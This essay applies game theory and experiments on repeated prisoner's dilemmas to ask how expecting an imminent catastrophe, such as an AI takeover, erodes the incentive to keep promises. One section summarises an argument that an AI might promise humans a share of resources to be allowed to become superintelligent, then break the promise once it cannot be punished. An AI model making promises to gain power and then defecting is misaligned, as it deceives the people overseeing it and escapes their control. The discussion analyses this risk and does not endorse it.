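# How expecting imminent catastrophe weakens the incentive to keep trust

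## The argument that trust stops paying when the end is near

People who lie or break promises usually suffer for it later, when others stop believing them or refuse to deal with them. This deterrent weakens when people know that few or no further dealings will follow, so they tend to cooperate less. Economists call this drop in cooperation the last-period effect. Familiar small-scale examples are a tenant about to move out and a firm about to close. The same reasoning applies on a larger scale to people who expect a catastrophe that would end everyone's future at once.

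In *History of the Peloponnesian War* (book 2, chapter 53), Thucydides described this effect during the plague that struck Athens in 430 BC, early in the war with Sparta. He wrote that Athenians began to do openly what they had once done in secret. Few would endure hardship for honour, because they doubted that they would live to win it. Fear of the gods no longer restrained them, since the pious and the impious were dying alike. The law did not restrain them either, because "no one expected to live to be brought to trial for his offences".

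In this account, honour and law no longer restrained people because they expected to die before they could be rewarded or punished. Religion failed because a penalty deters only if the guilty fare worse than the innocent, and Athenians saw no such difference. A general catastrophe can therefore weaken restraint both because people expect to die before they are punished and because they see the guilty and the innocent suffer alike.

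As evidence of how Athenians really behaved, the passage is weak. The commentator in Livius' *Thucydides on the Plague* describes it as a moral story in the guise of a medical one, composed as a mirror to the funeral speech in which Pericles praises Athenian virtue. Thucydides also writes here about spending, pleasure and crime, and mentions no broken agreements. The extension to promises is a modern one, and it runs roughly as follows:

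1. Keeping a promise, or telling an unwelcome truth, often costs something now.
2. Self-interested people bear that cost because later dealings repay it. Others go on trusting them, and would have punished a breach.
3. The more later dealings people expect, the more this repayment is worth to them.
4. People who expect a catastrophe soon expect few later dealings.
5. Their self-interested reason for honesty therefore weakens, and if they had no other reason, cheating pays.

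The conclusion is about an incentive, so it does not imply that people who expect a catastrophe will start to lie. Many of them have other reasons to be honest, and people do not always act on their incentives. The fourth premise also may not hold, because someone who thinks a catastrophe fairly likely can still expect, on average, many further dealings.

### Why repeated dealings can make honesty pay

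Game theorists study the second and third premises with the prisoner's dilemma. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing, whatever the other does. Both confess, and both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), most writers credit the discovery of the dilemma to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences.

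The same structure fits an exchange of promises. Suppose Ann and Ben have each promised the other a favour. The table shows Ann's payoff, which is 1 if both keep their promises and 0 if both break them. The extra amount she gains by breaking her promise when Ben keeps his is g, and the amount she loses by keeping hers when Ben breaks his is ℓ. Both are positive.

| | Ben keeps his promise | Ben breaks his promise |
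|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps her promise** | 1 | −ℓ |
| **Ann breaks her promise** | 1 + g | 0 |

Ann does better by breaking her promise whatever Ben does. If he keeps his, she gets 1 + g instead of 1, and if he breaks his, she gets 0 instead of −ℓ. Ben faces the same choice, so two self-interested people who meet once will both cheat and each get 0, although each could have had 1 if both had kept their promises.

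This changes in a repeated game, where the same parties face the same choice many times and can respond to what happened before. Suppose Ben keeps faith until Ann first cheats, and never does afterwards. If she cheats today, she gains g once but loses 1 in every later round. She therefore does better to keep faith if n, the number of further rounds she expects on average, is greater than g. Her promise is then self-enforcing, meaning that it is in her interest to keep it because of what she would later lose by breaking it. John Nash had described Ben's strategy by 1952, in comments on Flood's draft report, and noted that it can sustain cooperation when the game has no fixed last round. As *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts, Nash also saw that a constant chance of the game ending is equivalent to a rate of interest, so in this model a person who fears the end behaves like an impatient person.

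When everyone knows which round is last, trust is hard to sustain even in the first round because of backward induction, which means working out what to do now by reasoning from the last round back to the first. Trust is easier to sustain when people don't know which round will be last.

Few people deal with a single partner forever, so reputation also matters. A person's reputation is what others believe about how that person will act, based on what they have seen or heard of past conduct. It allows people who weren't cheated to punish the cheater. If Ann cheats Ben and Carla hears of it, Carla may treat Ann differently, so Ann has a reason to be honest even with people she will never meet again. This works only if the news travels and those who hear it can act on it. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, Wolitzky (2022) treats the scope for cooperation as depending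 on who deals with whom, what people know, and which rewards and punishments are available to them.

Reputation also explains why a common end, one that stops everyone's future at once, is worse for trust than an ordinary last period. A shopkeeper about to retire still has neighbours who will remember whether she was honest, and perhaps a buyer who cares about the business's good name. If she expects a catastrophe to kill them all, she loses these reasons to be honest.

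Laboratory experiments support the basic mechanism. Volunteers usually play a prisoner's dilemma for money, and chance decides after each round whether there will be another. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found that cooperation was about four times as common with a 75% chance of another round as in games played once. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016) later pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. It estimated that, at one fixed set of payoffs, players in their fifteenth game would cooperate in the opening round about 20% of the time when the chance of another round was 10.5%, and 81% of the time when it was 89.5%.

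The same players had responded much less in their first game, when the two estimates were 49% and 62%. People seem to learn from repeated experience how much the length of the future matters, and nobody has repeated experience of the end of the world. The argument may therefore influence a person facing such an end for the first time less than the theory implies. Even among experienced players, a fifth still opened by cooperating at the lowest continuation probability, where cheating earns more whatever the partner does.

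### Three versions of the argument

People who say that a looming catastrophe licenses dishonesty may mean quite different things by it, and they often run them together.

**"I will not be punished."** This is the argument in the numbered premises, and the argument of the Athenians who expected to die before their trials. It is a last-period argument, so if the end moves further off, n rises and the case for cheating weakens. It is also an argument for selfish people, since it depends only on what the cheat expects to suffer.

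The argument that high stakes excuse a lie does not depend directly on how near the catastrophe is. A campaigner might believe that a false statistic would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives in expectation, and the campaigner may conclude that the lie is justified. The calculation would be the same for a danger due in a hundred years, if the lie had the same effect and as many people were alive then. An early date can matter indirectly, by leaving less time for honest methods to work, which is probably why this argument is so easy to mistake for one about the end being near.

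If exposure and punishment were certain to follow within a week, a person who had counted on impunity would no longer have a reason to lie. The campaigner might well lie anyway and accept the punishment, believing that 80 million lives are worth it. Faster detection and heavier penalties would therefore deter the selfish liar but might do little to stop the altruistic one, unless exposure would also wreck the cause the lie was meant to serve.

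**"Others will cheat first, so I must."** Here Ann may have no wish to cheat at all. She fears being the one who keeps faith while Ben does not, and so gets −ℓ. Suppose she thinks there is a chance p that Ben will keep faith for as long as she does, and a chance 1 − p that he will cheat from the start and never stop. If she keeps faith until he cheats her, she can expect p(1 + n) − (1 − p)ℓ. If she cheats from the start, she can expect p(1 + g). Keeping faith is the better choice when

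p(n − g) > (1 − p)ℓ.

The left-hand side includes the number of further rounds, so this too is a last-period argument. Suppose g and ℓ are again 0.5. With a continuation probability of 89.5%, Ann can expect about 8.5 further rounds, and she should keep faith if she thinks there is at least a 6% chance that Ben is trustworthy. With a continuation probability of 50%, she can expect only one further round, and that chance must be above 50%. If she expects only half a round, she shouldn't keep faith however confident she is in Ben.

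Dal Bó and Fréchette found that this kind of doubt matters in practice. Experienced players with a 50% chance of another round cooperated only about half the time, although mutual cooperation was a stable outcome for self-interested players at those payoffs. Cooperation was also rarer where ℓ was larger. If players had worried only about their own temptation to cheat a faithful partner, ℓ should have made no difference, because only the victim of cheating suffers that loss. Players cooperated at high rates only where cooperating was still a good choice for someone quite unsure of what their partner would do.

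People can also fear being cheated first even if they don't expect a catastrophe themselves. Ann has reason to fear this if she thinks Ben expects a catastrophe, or if she thinks he suspects her of expecting one.

### Catastrophe and victory

So far "the end" has meant a disaster that leaves nobody to punish anyone. Trust can fail in a similar way when one party wins so completely that the others survive but can no longer punish it.

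Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, describe such a victory in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that people could still shut down. It promises to devote a good share of the universe's resources to human flourishing if people let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Once it has grown, nobody can punish it for breaking its promise. They compare it to the European colonists who broke treaties with Native American nations once those nations could no longer resist, and to the rulers who turned on their backers after taking power.

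Yudkowsky and Soares note that some Europeans mostly kept their agreements even when they had the power to break them. Their conclusion about AI also rests on the claim that an AI is unlikely to value promise-keeping for its own sake. Without that claim, the absence of punishment would show only that the AI could break its promise safely. Still, people deciding whether to accept a promise cannot tell in advance whether the side that gains power will keep it, and a deal that would have benefited both sides may fail for that reason alone.

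The same reasoning applies to human winners, such as a company or government that gains control of a decisive technology. They may be far more tempted to cheat than people who expect a catastrophe, because they keep the proceeds afterwards. Someone who cheats before a catastrophe can enjoy the proceeds only until the end comes, which is why Thucydides' Athenians resolved to spend quickly.

An approaching catastrophe weakens promises that fall due before it, whereas an expected victory weakens those that fall due after it, such as a promise to share the benefits. The date of the victory hardly matters, because a promise to share is no easier to enforce if the win is twenty years away than if it is two.

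### Why the question is live for AI

Some of the people closest to AI development now expect an end of one kind or the other within a few years. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*. He said the odds were "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible.

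In an interview a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slowed development. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge, and that people would be as unable to stop them as a lone individual is to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require it. The argument about trust could still apply to a takeover that people survived, because they might remember who had lied to them in 2026 but have no working courts or elections through which to hold the liars accountable.

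Other well-informed people expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median forecast of 2040 for full automation and a 10% to 20% chance that AI will improve itself explosively in the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts that chance above 50%. Expected horizons therefore range from roughly three years for people with short timelines, who expect AI able to transform or destroy civilisation within a few years, to about fourteen for Erdil. These forecasts are not directly comparable with Christiano's, because AI could bring full automation without a catastrophe or improve explosively without taking over.

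People with these different forecasts work in the same field and make agreements with one another. Someone who shares Erdil's forecast has the usual reasons to protect a reputation they may need into the 2040s. But if they make an agreement with someone who shares Christiano's forecast, they have to ask how much that person still cares about being trusted in 2030.

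## When the end date is known: cooperation unravels from the last round

The case for cheating before the end is strongest when everyone knows exactly when the end will come. Game theorists can then prove that rational, selfish players will cheat from the first round, however far off the last one is. In experiments, however, people tend to cooperate until shortly before the end, partly because a few sincere people can make honesty worthwhile for selfish ones.

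### Backward induction in a ten-round game

Suppose Ann and Ben will exchange favours ten times and then never deal with each other again. Let g and ℓ both be 1. In each round Ann gets 1 if both keep their promises, 2 if only she cheats, −1 if only Ben cheats, and 0 if both cheat. If both keep their promises in every round, each gets a total of 10.

It is easiest to start from the last round, where there is no future to think about, as Rasmusen (2005) explains in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*:

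1. Round 10 is like a single meeting between strangers, so both cheat.
2. In round 9, both foresee this. Ben will cheat in round 10 whether or not Ann keeps faith now, so she has no future cooperation to protect. Only the payoff from round 9 matters, and both cheat again.
3. In round 8, both foresee cheating in rounds 9 and 10, and they cheat for the same reason.
4. The reasoning repeats back to round 1. Both players cheat ten times, and each ends up with 0.

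A longer game doesn't help. With a thousand rounds the argument has more steps but the same conclusion.

The argument needs strong assumptions. Ann and Ben must both know which round is the last. Both must be rational and selfish, meaning that each chooses whatever maximises their own total payoff. All of this must also be common knowledge, which means that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit.

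The reasoning requires one more layer of knowledge for each earlier round. Ann cheats in round 9 because she knows that Ben is selfish and will cheat in round 10. To cheat in round 8, she must also know that Ben knows she is selfish. If he didn't know this, he might cooperate in round 9, hoping that she would repay him in round 10. By round 1, the reasoning requires nine layers.

*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible.

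Ann's best plan also depends on what she believes about Ben. If he keeps faith until she cheats him, she does best to keep faith for nine rounds and cheat in the tenth, which earns her 11, while cheating from the start would earn her only 2. Backward induction leads her to cheat at once only because it rules out Ben being that kind of person.

### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten made this problem famous with a story about a chain store. In Rasmusen's version, the chain has branches in 20 markets, and a rival in each market decides in turn whether to open a competing store. Once a rival has opened, the chain can start a price war, which hurts both firms, or share the market, which is more profitable.

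In the last of the 20 markets, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market. The 19th rival knows this and has no reason to fear a fight either, since fighting it could not deter the 20th. By backward induction, every rival enters and the chain never fights, even though fighting the first rival seems an obvious way to scare off the other 19.

In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning". He linked it to the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, and thought that explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality. The chain wants a reputation for ferocity and Ann wants one for honesty, but either reputation would be worthless in the last round and so seems to be worthless in every earlier round.

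### Why a selfish player may imitate a sincere one

Eight years later, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, changed one assumption and showed that fully rational players might cooperate. Ann now thinks Ben is probably selfish, but that there is a small chance he is a sincere reciprocator, who cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever Ann did in the round before.

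This gives a selfish Ben something to lose. If he cheats Ann while she is cooperating, he reveals that he is selfish, so backward induction applies and both of them cheat until the end. If he acts as a sincere person would, she cannot tell the difference, and she may gain by continuing to cooperate.

The full solution is complicated, but the arithmetic is manageable in a game where only Ben can cheat. In each of ten rounds, Ann decides whether to trust him. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does and he keeps his promise, both get 1. If he cheats, he gets 2 and she loses 1. At the start, she thinks there is a 10% chance that he is sincere and will never cheat.

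In round 10, a selfish Ben will certainly cheat. Ann gains 1 by trusting him if he is sincere and loses 1 if he isn't, so she trusts him only if she thinks he is at least 50% likely to be sincere.

In equilibrium, a selfish Ben cheats some of the time in round 9, just often enough that a kept promise raises Ann's estimate of the chance that he is sincere to 50%. If he were certain to keep his promise, Ann would learn nothing from it, because a sincere Ben would keep it too. But if he were certain to cheat, a kept promise would convince Ann that he was sincere, so he would do better to keep it, win her complete trust and cheat her in round 10.

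Ann trusts him in round 9 only if the overall chance that he keeps his promise is at least 50%. When he keeps a promise that he had a 50% chance of keeping, her estimate of the probability that he is sincere doubles. She therefore needs an estimate of at least 25% before round 9 and 12.5% before round 8, and the minimum halves with each earlier round. The table gives the complete solution, assuming she has trusted him and he has kept his promises up to that point.

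| Round | Lowest estimate at which Ann trusts Ben | Ann's estimate that Ben is sincere | Chance that Ann trusts Ben | Chance that a selfish Ben keeps his promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 to 6** | 0.1% rising to 3.1% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| **7** | 6.25% | 10% | 100% | 78% |
| **8** | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 43% |
| **9** | 25% | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| **10** | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In the last three rounds, Ann does equally well on average whether or not she trusts Ben. She trusts him half the time, the exact rate that makes a selfish Ben willing to keep some promises and break others.

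Ann knows that Ben is probably selfish, yet he is certain to keep his promises for the first six of ten rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, he would keep them for the first 996. The unreliable period is the last four rounds in both games because its length depends on Ann's initial estimate of the chance that Ben isn't selfish, not on the length of the game. Each time that estimate halves, the unreliable period grows by only one round, and at 1% it would last seven.

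Kreps and colleagues proved a similar result for the full game, in which both players can cheat. The number of rounds with any cheating has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the game's length. They acknowledge that this ceiling is very loose. With the payoffs used here and a 10% chance of sincerity, it guarantees unbroken cooperation only while more than about 80 rounds remain, and only in equilibria that leave no room for both players to do better. Cooperation may well occur in a ten-round game, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

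They also found that cooperation can survive even when Ann knows that Ben is selfish, as long as his selfishness is not common knowledge. If Ben isn't sure that she knows, he will keep imitating a sincere person in the hope of fooling her, and she will pretend to be fooled because she gains from his good behaviour.

The kind of doubt matters, however. Kreps and colleagues also considered a version in which each player thinks the other may enjoy mutual cooperation. That version has one equilibrium in which both players cooperate until near the end and another in which both cheat from the start. Each player therefore needs some reason to expect the other to cooperate before trying it.

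### Two experiments that seemed to disagree

The early experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether people learn to cheat earlier. Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 people play 25 ten-round games, each against a new anonymous opponent. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end. On average, they intended to start cheating in round 9.2 in the 13th game and round 7.4 in the 25th. People seemed to be learning backward induction one step at a time.

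In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), Andreoni and Miller reported what looked like the opposite of unraveling. In one of their groups, 14 people played 20 games of ten rounds. On average, the first cheating in a pair came in round 1.5 of the first game, but in round 5.5 of the last game.

Andreoni and Miller tested the theory of Kreps and colleagues. As the theory predicts, players cooperated most overall when they had a 50% chance of facing a computer that always reciprocated, and least when they met a new partner in every round and so had no reputation to build.

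Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, suggested how to reconcile the two findings. They reanalysed the raw data from 340 participants in five earlier studies, including Andreoni and Miller's, and ran a new experiment with 212 students at New York University. They concluded that players learn two things at once that push the average in opposite directions.

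Players first learn to follow a consistent plan. Beginners often cheat, return to cooperation and then cheat again. With experience, most settle on what Embrey and colleagues call a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a chosen round or until the other player cheats, whichever comes first, and then cheat until the end. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 29% in the first game to 79% in the last. As haphazard early cheating disappears, the first cheating happens later on average.

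Players who have settled on a round in which to start cheating then learn to start earlier. If Ben is going to start cheating in round 8, Ann does best to start in round 7. Once Ben learns to expect that, he does best to start in round 6. People arrive at this backward induction through experience rather than by reasoning it out in advance.

Andreoni and Miller's average combined both kinds of learning, and the first was stronger over 20 games. Selten and Stoecker tried to measure when players intended to cheat, which probably captured mostly the second kind. The explanation of Selten and Stoecker's result is less certain because Embrey and colleagues didn't have the earlier data. In their *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, they also point out that Selten and Stoecker inferred some intentions from players' written comments, and that the group whose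 intentions they measured changed from game to game. The fall from 9.2 to 7.4 may partly reflect changes in who was in the group.

The new experiment gives better evidence, because it includes both measures for the same players. In the version most favourable to cooperation, the average round of first cheating moved later, from 3.7 in the first game to 5.1 in the 30th. But among pairs who got through the first round without cheating, it moved earlier. The most common round for cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

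### What determines how fast trust unravels

Embrey and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the payoffs. Half of the versions had four rounds and half had eight. In the "easy" versions g was 1 and ℓ was 1.42. In the "hard" ones g was 3 and ℓ was 2.83, so players gained more by cheating and lost more by being cheated. Each student played 20 or 30 games of a single version, with a new random partner each time.

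The earlier formula p(n − g) > (1 − p)ℓ gives the confidence in Ben that Ann needs in each version. With n now the known number of further rounds, she should keep faith if her confidence is above

p = ℓ / (n − g + ℓ).

With ten rounds and both g and ℓ equal to 1, the answer is 1/9, or about 11%. The table compares this figure with what the students did.

| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperated in first round, games 1–15 | Cooperated in first round, games 16–30 | Cooperated in last round, games 16–30 |
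|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard, 4 rounds** | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| **Hard, 8 rounds** | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| **Easy, 4 rounds** | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| **Easy, 8 rounds** | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Cooperation almost vanished in the last round of every version, but first-round cooperation varied greatly between versions. If backward induction fully explained behaviour, first-round cooperation would also have been near zero in all of them.

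The two middle rows help to explain why people cooperate more in longer games. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the hard eight-round version and the easy four-round version required the same confidence, and first-round cooperation in the two was statistically indistinguishable. A distant end therefore seems to support trust mainly because there is more to gain from cooperating in the meantime and only a little to lose by trying, rather than because eight steps of backward induction are harder to work out than four.

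To estimate how far the unravelling would go with more practice, Embrey and colleagues modelled how each student learned and simulated many more games. In the easy eight-round version, simulated players still cooperated in the first round more than 80% of the time after long experience. By the 1,000th game, however, cooperation had fallen to 20% in round 4 and 1% in round 8. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had similarly found that partial cooperation could flourish for long periods in simulated evolving populations before it died out.

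In most of these experiments, individuals decide alone, but companies and governments often decide in groups. An appendix by Embrey and colleagues describes an experiment by Kagel and McGee in which teams of two discussed each choice. Teams started cheating earlier than individuals, and their cooperation unravelled faster. They tried to cheat one round before their opponents, apparently without considering that their opponents might plan the same. Deliberation may therefore make cooperation collapse sooner, although cooperation persisted among teams as well.

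### How much of the cooperation is sincere

If Ann and Ben both cooperate until round 8 and then cheat, it is hard to tell why they stopped cooperating. A selfish player stops because too few rounds remain to make keeping trust worthwhile, but a sincere player may also stop for fear of being cheated first.

Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, designed a game that separates fear of being cheated from other motives for cheating in the last round. Of the 180 people they recruited at Tilburg University, 60 played the main version. One player in each pair moved first. After every round there was a 60% chance of another, and players chose in advance what they would do if the current round was the last and if it wasn't. Second movers also chose separately for whether the first mover had cooperated or cheated. Those who cheated a cooperative partner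 only in the last round could not have been acting out of fear of being cheated.

Among second movers, 44% of plans were to cheat whatever happened. Another 33% were to return cooperation only if another round would follow, which is how a selfish person protecting a reputation would act. Only 6% were to return cooperation even in the last round but punish cheating, and about 5% were to cooperate unconditionally. Reputation-building accounted for 57% of second movers' cooperation.

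These results fit the theory of Kreps and colleagues well. Reuben and Suetens had made the expected future slightly too short for cooperation to benefit players who knew each other to be selfish. Under some simplifying assumptions, they calculated that imitating a sincere reciprocator would still be worthwhile if just 2.8% of first movers were sincere. In practice, imitators could expect 48.0 points, almost as many as the 48.1 that consistent cheats could expect.

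In the main version, players cooperated less in last rounds than in earlier ones, by about 33 percentage points. Second movers who had cooperated only to protect their reputations accounted for about 14 points of the drop. First movers accounted for about 19 points, more than half, and Reuben and Suetens argue that they stopped cooperating because they expected to be cheated.

The 6% estimate is fragile because it represents only about two of the 30 people who were second movers in the main version. Each pair also played just one game, which lasted fewer than three rounds on average, and people with more experience might have behaved differently.

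Other evidence fits the theory less well. In *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) showed first movers how their partners had behaved in an earlier experiment. Overall cooperation increased, even though the disclosure should have removed the chance to build a false reputation, and with it much of the reason for selfish people to cooperate. First movers became more trusting when they saw good histories, but no less trusting when they saw bad ones. People may be more willing to trust, and less inclined to reason about their partners' motives, than Kreps and colleagues assumed.

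### Whether sincere people can stop the unravelling

A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, which is too short to show where slow unravelling ends. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) therefore ran an experiment online over 20 consecutive weekdays in August 2015, reported in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The 94 people who completed it played 20 ten-round games each day, each game with a random anonymous partner, and made nearly 375,000 choices in total. Both g and ℓ were 1, as in the example of Ann and Ben.

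For about a week, players followed the familiar pattern of starting to cheat in earlier and earlier rounds. But from day 7 to day 20, the round in which cheating began did not change significantly from one day to the next. Overall cooperation stayed above 84% throughout the experiment.

Mao and colleagues attribute this to 36 of the players, almost 40%, whom they call resilient cooperators. From day 7 on, these players played at least 80% of their games without any plan to cheat first. They kept doing so even though others exploited them in the final rounds, and from the second day they earned significantly less than everyone else. The other 58 gradually learned to cheat sooner. One player who cooperated at first explained that "it became evident that I was only being cheated over and over again".

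The remaining players had good reason not to cheat too early, because someone who cheats in round 6 gives up several rounds of cooperation with a partner who may well have continued to the end. In simulations with 40% resilient cooperators, selfish players settled on cheating from about round 9, and cooperation remained stable for 4,000 games. Without any resilient cooperators, cheating spread back to round 1. Cooperation eventually collapsed completely when the share of resilient cooperators was below about 10%.

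It is unclear how far the 40% figure applies elsewhere. It is much higher than the 6% of sincere reciprocators that Reuben and Suetens found, but the two numbers measure different things. In Tilburg, a second mover who knew that the partner had already cooperated in the last round could defect for extra money without risk. Mao's players chose at the same time as their partners and returned to the same group for weeks. Some of the resilient cooperators said they cared about fairness or about the other player, but others thought cooperation was the rational choice in such a long experiment. Players who reasoned this way might not have kept cooperating if the whole experiment had been about to end permanently.

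### How late the damage comes

A known end date therefore tends to destroy trust late rather than immediately. Sincere cooperators can delay the collapse, or even stop it before it reaches back to the first round, partly by keeping their own promises and partly by giving selfish people someone to imitate. If everyone became convinced that there were no sincere cooperators, and knew that everyone else was convinced too, the backward-induction argument would again apply in full.

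"Late" here is measured in dealings left, not calendar time. In the example where Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that Ben is sincere, he becomes unreliable in the last four rounds. If they deal every week, that is the last month. If they make one agreement a year, it is the last four years, so a catastrophe expected within four years would already be close enough to undermine their trust.

Every round in these experiments was worth the same, but the stakes in real agreements vary, and one large temptation can bring the betrayal forward. In round 5 of the example, a selfish Ben can expect to earn 3 more from later rounds if he keeps his promise. If the stakes in that round alone were k times as large as usual, he would get 2k by cheating and k + 3 in total by keeping his promise. When k is above 3, cheating earns him more, so Ann can no longer count on him, even though half the game remains.

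## When the end date is uncertain: the risk per year and the time it takes to be found out

Nobody knows whether or when an AI catastrophe will come. Ann and Ben therefore can't be sure that any round is their last, so they can't use backward induction, which starts from a known final round. Ann's incentive to keep her promises depends instead on how likely a catastrophe is to come before others can punish her for breaking them.

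### The condition for a self-enforcing promise

Suppose the continuation probability δ, the chance of another round, is the same after every round. As before, Ben keeps his promises only until Ann first cheats, and she gets 1 from a round if both keep their promises, 0 if both cheat, and 1 + g if only she cheats.

1. If Ann keeps faith, she gets 1 now, 1 in the next round with probability δ, 1 in the round after that with probability δ², and so on. The total is 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ).
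2. If she cheats now, she gets 1 + g at once and nothing afterwards.
3. Keeping faith is at least as good if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

This is equivalent to the earlier rule that n, the expected number of further rounds, must be at least g, because n equals δ/(1 − δ). The chance of another round, δ, must be at least 50% when g is 1, 75% when g is 3 and 90% when g is 9.

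If the condition holds in the first round, it holds in every later one, because with a constant δ Ann has as much future ahead of her in round 50 as she had in round 1. If the end date were known, she would have less future left after each round.

Selfish players can sustain cooperation when the threshold is met, but it is still an equilibrium for both to cheat from the start, however high δ is. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, 53% of players cooperated in the first round of their fifteenth game when the threshold was met, compared with 17% when it wasn't. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011) reports an earlier experiment of theirs in which cooperation below the threshold fell to low levels as players gained experience.

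If Ann thinks Ben is equally likely to keep faith and to cheat from the start, the threshold rises to (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), where ℓ is again what she loses by keeping faith when he cheats. With g and ℓ both 1, the threshold is 67% instead of 50%. In the pooled results, this stricter threshold separated high from low cooperation slightly better, with 63% of experienced players cooperating above it and 20% below it.

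### Experiments with a random end

People might cooperate more at a high continuation probability simply because they expect a longer game, whether or not they know when it will end. Dal Bó tested this with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half the sessions, a four-sided die decided after each round whether the game went on. In the other half, players knew the number of rounds, which Dal Bó set to the average length of the random games. The table shows how many players cooperated in the first round. It leaves out the first three games of each type, when players were still learning.

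| Average number of rounds | Random end | Known end |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 9% | 10% |
| **2** | 31% | 13% |
| **4** | 46% | 35% |

In the longest games, the gap widened as play went on. By the fourth round, 35% of players still cooperated when the end was random, compared with 11% when they knew the round was the last.

Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs that differed only slightly. In the first, g was 1.17, which put the threshold at 54%. In the second, g was 0.83 and the threshold was 45%. When the chance of another round was 50%, between the two thresholds, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. When the chance was 75%, above both thresholds, the figures were much closer, at 21% and 26%.

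A random end does not always help. Dal Bó and Fréchette mention an experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues on contributions to a shared fund, in which people gave no more overall when the end was random. Their contributions did, however, fall less between the first round and the last.

In all of these experiments, players also had to guess what their partners would do. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) removed that uncertainty. Each participant played 24 games against a computer, knowing that it would cooperate until they first cheated and then cheat until the game ended. The value of g was 1, so the best strategy was to cooperate throughout when the continuation probability was above 0.5 and to cheat throughout otherwise. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% when that probability was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7.

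Participants cooperated in 48% of first rounds, when the best policy was to do so in 33%. But many then cheated partway through games in which they should have kept cooperating, and cooperation fell as a game went on. Duffy and colleagues suspect that these players were "sniping", or trying to cheat in the round they guessed would be the last. Players who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to snipe. Since the chance of the game ending never changed, they had no basis for guessing, and sniping only cost them money. If people treat a catastrophe in the same way, some will act on a hunch about the date even when their stated forecast gives them no reason to.

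Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran similar tests on language models in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They entered several models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, again with g equal to 1, and told them the chance that each round would be the last. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time when that chance was 10%, 77% when it was 25%, and 2% when it was 75%, which is high enough for cheating to pay. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 88%, 87% and 96% of the time at the same three levels, and at 75% other players exploited it until it was eliminated. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and successful strategies multiplied as it went on, so Gemini's 2% may partly reflect the growing number of cheats it faced.

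Newer models respond more to whether a game may continue than to how long it is likely to last. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always cheated in a single game. They often cooperated in a repeated game, at about the same rate whether the probability of another round was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. With the payoffs used, a selfish player facing a faithful partner does better by cooperating whenever that probability is above 0.5, so it has no reason to treat the three differently.

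### From a forecast to a risk per year

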